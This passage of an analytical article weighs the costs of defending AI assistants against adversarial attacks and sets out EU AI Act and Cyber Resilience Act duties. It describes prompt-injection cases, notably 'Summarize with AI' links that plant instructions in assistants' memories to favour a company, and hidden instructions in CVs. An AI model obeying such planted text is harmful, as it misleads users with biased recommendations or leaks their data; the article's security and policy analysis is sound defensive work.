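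If the vendor counts only its own losses, the defence saves

$$8 \times 30{,}000 = €240{,}000,$$

which is far less than it costs. If the vendor counts its customers' losses too, the defence saves

$$8 \times (30{,}000 + 200{,}000) = €1{,}840{,}000.$$

The defence would leave the vendor €760,000 worse off, but the vendor and its customers together €840,000 better off. A vendor that correctly calculates only its own gains and losses will therefore accept a risk that is not worth accepting for the vendor and its customers combined.

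Customers could solve this by paying more. An extra €1,000 per company would cover the full cost of the defence, and each company would save €1,600 a year on average. But customers would have to know that the defence works, and published robustness scores depend heavily on who ran the attacks. Alternatively, a law or contract could make the vendor bear more of the loss. The vendor would break even on the defence if it had to bear €125,000 per leak.

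The likelihood of a leak matters just as much. If it is 0.5% instead of 1%, the defence prevents four leaks and saves everyone a combined €920,000, so accepting the risk is the better choice. Few companies could say which percentage is more accurate.

### Why defenders have put these attacks low on the list

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-developed case for accepting the risk. The team, which included staff of Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence, argues that real attackers usually have cheaper options than the optimised adversarial examples that academics study. A defender should therefore estimate the attacker's costs and benefits first, because even a very damaging attack may not justify a defence if nobody would bother to carry it out. They quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who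 asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks that were more common already got past detection. Some practitioners gave similar reasons in interviews for leaving their models undefended.

An attacker who fools a model may still be stopped by other defences. In Facebook's defences against spam, the classifier that examines a post's content is the last of four layers. The earlier layers check whether a script is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a normal user's account. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one stopped a failed attempt. The mailbox assistant has less protection of this kind, since anyone can send an email and a single message may be enough for an attack to succeed.

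Apruzzese and colleagues also did the study of phishing pages that NIST's taxonomy cites. In the study's 100 possible adversarial examples, the attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped it in 20, and removed both the name and the logo in six.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove how these pages were made. The sample also contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it excludes any page an attacker altered so well that the detector confidently called it harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly successful, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

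An evasion contest in 2021 gives some idea of how much effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners sent the detectors only 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team sent 9,982. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but the winners were two scientists who made their last submission on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues use these results to show that query counts don't measure human effort. The results also show that one skilled person could defeat all seven detectors in less than two weeks, which a criminal might consider little work.

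The argument for accepting the risk is that other attacks are easier and should be dealt with first. That was a reasonable assumption for image classifiers in 2022. It is less reasonable for language models, because an attacker can now manipulate a model by writing a sentence.

### Manipulation as marketing

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were planting instructions in the memories of AI assistants. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that keeps memories between conversations could then favour that company when the user asked for a recommendation weeks later.

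Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other industries, and one sold security products. None appeared to be a criminal operation. A free software package provides code for the buttons, and The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes another tool that creates the links with one click. Both are advertised by their promoters as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

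These attackers don't compute gradients either, so Apruzzese and colleagues were right about the methods attackers use. But manipulating the model is now the easy option, which removes much of the reason for giving it low priority. This also fits what participants in the 2022 workshop expected, that attacks would be most common if they brought clear financial or strategic benefits.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, though. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own Copilot. The serious harms it describes, such as a finance chief signing a contract worth millions on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. The finding therefore supports a higher estimate of how often people try, but is little help in estimating the average damage.

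Better separation of instructions from data wouldn't necessarily stop these attacks, because the planted words arrive in the field where the user types, and the assistant's software treats them as the user's own request. The vendor could make the assistant wait for the user before running a prompt from a link, or ask before it saves a memory.

### Accepting a risk and passing it on

A company's head of security accepts a risk if she knows roughly how often attacks succeed, could switch the assistant off, and is responsible for the company's losses. A vendor that puts a warning in the manual does not accept the risk in this sense, because it decides to leave the flaw in place but its customers bear most of the harm. The same can be true of a vendor that excludes reports as low-risk.

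Vendors can pass on a risk by warning users to avoid the danger themselves, or by writing terms of use that make the customer bear the loss. They can also adopt "shared responsibility", a phrase from cloud computing, which means that the vendor secures the service and the customer secures the way it is set up and used. This division is fair if the customer has a setting that stops outgoing email, but much less fair if the failure happens inside a model that the customer can't inspect or change.

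Transferring risk can also weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent leaks. Suppose new terms of use in the invented example end refunds, which cuts the vendor's loss per leak from €30,000 to €10,000 and raises the customer's to €220,000. The total harm is the same, but the defence now saves the vendor only €80,000 a year instead of €240,000, so the vendor has even less reason to buy it.

Users can have a lot to do to follow a security warning. In a post on memory poisoning, Microsoft tells them to check where links lead, treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as program downloads, and review their assistant's saved memories. Yet it also says that users who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it". Microsoft also filters prompts and monitors for new attacks, so it isn't relying on the warning alone.

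Some of the people harmed never had a choice about accepting the risk. If the mailbox assistant leaks a contract, the supplier whose prices are in it also loses, but may not know that its customer uses an assistant. An honest company loses business when a competitor plants a recommendation. Neither company has a contract with the assistant's vendor. Harm to outsiders like these is one reason for the law to limit what vendors and customers can agree between themselves.

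### The EU AI Act

Under Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples, which the Article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". According to the non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the measures should suit the system's risks and context.

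The law requires providers of these systems to address susceptibility to adversarial examples, so they can't simply dismiss it as normal model behavior. A provider who can't prevent every attack may still comply by detecting attacks and limiting their effects, and the words "where appropriate" leave room for some accepted risk.

The Act's high-risk systems include sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which Annex I covers. The revised dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. An ordinary mailbox assistant falls under neither annex. The recruiter's system that scores CVs falls under Annex III, so its provider will have to consider applicants who hide instructions in their CVs.

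Even that case isn't entirely clear. Article 15(5) doesn't mention prompt injection, although its general wording seems broad enough to include it. A provider might argue that an applicant is authorised to submit any text, much as a vendor can deny that an email crossed a security boundary. A jailbreak is harder to bring under the article, because the person attempting it is usually the user and not a third party.

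The Act also doesn't specify how much resilience is enough. For example, Article 15 doesn't determine whether it is acceptable for 3% of hidden instructions to change a candidate's score. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards and measurement methods meant to fill such gaps. They also discuss Article 55, which concerns general-purpose models. The developer of the model inside a mailbox assistant may therefore have duties under the Act even if the assistant's vendor has none under Article 15.

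### What counts as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which applies to software and hardware in general, defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This is closer to NIST's definition than to the CVE Program's, since it doesn't require anyone to have violated a security policy. "Susceptibility" is a fairly good description of a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. If that tendency lets a stranger extract contracts from a product, it seems to meet the definition even if the model is working as designed.

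An *exploitable* vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Manufacturers must sell products without *known exploitable vulnerabilities*, according to the copy of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I at cyberresilienceact.eu. A strict reading could rule out any assistant that reads email from strangers, since prompt injection is widely known. It would be more workable to read the requirement as applying to the whole product. If ordinary software prevents the assistant from sending anything out, the model is still susceptible, but an attacker may be unable to use that weakness effectively. No authority has had to choose between these readings yet, because the requirement doesn't apply until 11 December 2027.

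The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers products that a manufacturer supplies to users. According to the law firm Orrick (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), software that runs only on the vendor's servers is usually outside the Act's scope. The Act does cover a cloud service if an installed product needs the service to perform a function and the product's manufacturer developed the service or had it developed. The table applies these rules to some of the earlier examples.

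| System | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox assistant used only in a browser | Not normally | Usually not |
| Mailbox assistant installed as an app, with the vendor's own cloud service | Not normally | Yes, including the cloud service |
| Mailbox assistant installed as an app, with another company's hosted model | Not normally | The app, but probably not the model |
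| CV-scoring system used only in a browser | Yes | Usually not |
| Phishing detector installed on customers' computers | Not normally | Yes |

Two vendors could therefore sell almost identical assistants but have different duties because only one offers an app. Cloud services outside the Act may fall under a separate EU directive on network security. The Act also excludes several kinds of product that have their own rules, including medical devices and motor vehicles, so it wouldn't cover a car's system for reading road signs.

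Some high-risk AI systems fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. For these systems, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if the manufacturer's declaration shows the required level of protection. The AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply. Orrick reports that the European Commission may publish guidance on the overlap.

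### How much risk a manufacturer may leave

The Act defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of likelihood and magnitude, as in the invented example. But under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, Orrick explains, a manufacturer has to judge the remaining risk against the level of security that the law requires, not against its own costs, commercial strategy or tolerance for risk. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The guidance is not legally binding, and it acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all risk.

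On this reading, the vendor in the example couldn't justify leaving the assistant unprotected just because the €1 million defence would save it only €240,000. It would have to show that the assistant is secure enough without the defence. Otherwise, it would need to buy the defence or reduce the risk another way, such as by removing the sending function.

Warnings also have a limited role. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, gives the example of a control system whose manual tells customers to use it only on trusted networks. This warning can't replace a login on the control interface, but it can support a documented assumption about where customers will use the system. By the same logic, a warning such as "do not summarise email from strangers" would be a poor substitute for a confirmation step, especially in a product whose purpose is to summarise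 email.

Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities effectively for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They need a policy for coordinated disclosure, and if they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to the component's maker and address it in their own product. If an assistant is built on another company's model, this duty could give the vendor a reason to tell the model's developer which attack worked, which Thacker's approach does not. It is less certain whether the duty applies to a model the vendor only reaches over the internet, and how the Act's definition of software as "computer code" applies to a model's weights.

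Manufacturers also have to test their products regularly. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests is not enough, because new threats may require new tests. Testing a language model against a fixed list of known prompt injections has this weakness.

### Reporting since September 2026

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an *actively exploited* vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The reporting duty doesn't depend on a patch. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so its deadline never starts if there is no such measure.

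Schutzwerk points out that the reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the duty continues after support for a product ends, but that manufacturers don't have to search old products for problems. A company that keeps few records of what its assistant reads and does may never learn that someone has exploited it. Until the testing requirements apply in December 2027, the Act does little to discourage companies from keeping so few records.

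A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on her own account doesn't meet this test, and EchoLeak probably wouldn't have either, since nobody reported malicious use. The "Summarize with AI" buttons are harder to classify. The companies behind them are legitimate businesses, and the user clicked the button, but she didn't know that it would also change her assistant's memory. Regulators have had less than a month to consider whether a marketing department can be a "malicious actor" and whether that click counts as permission.
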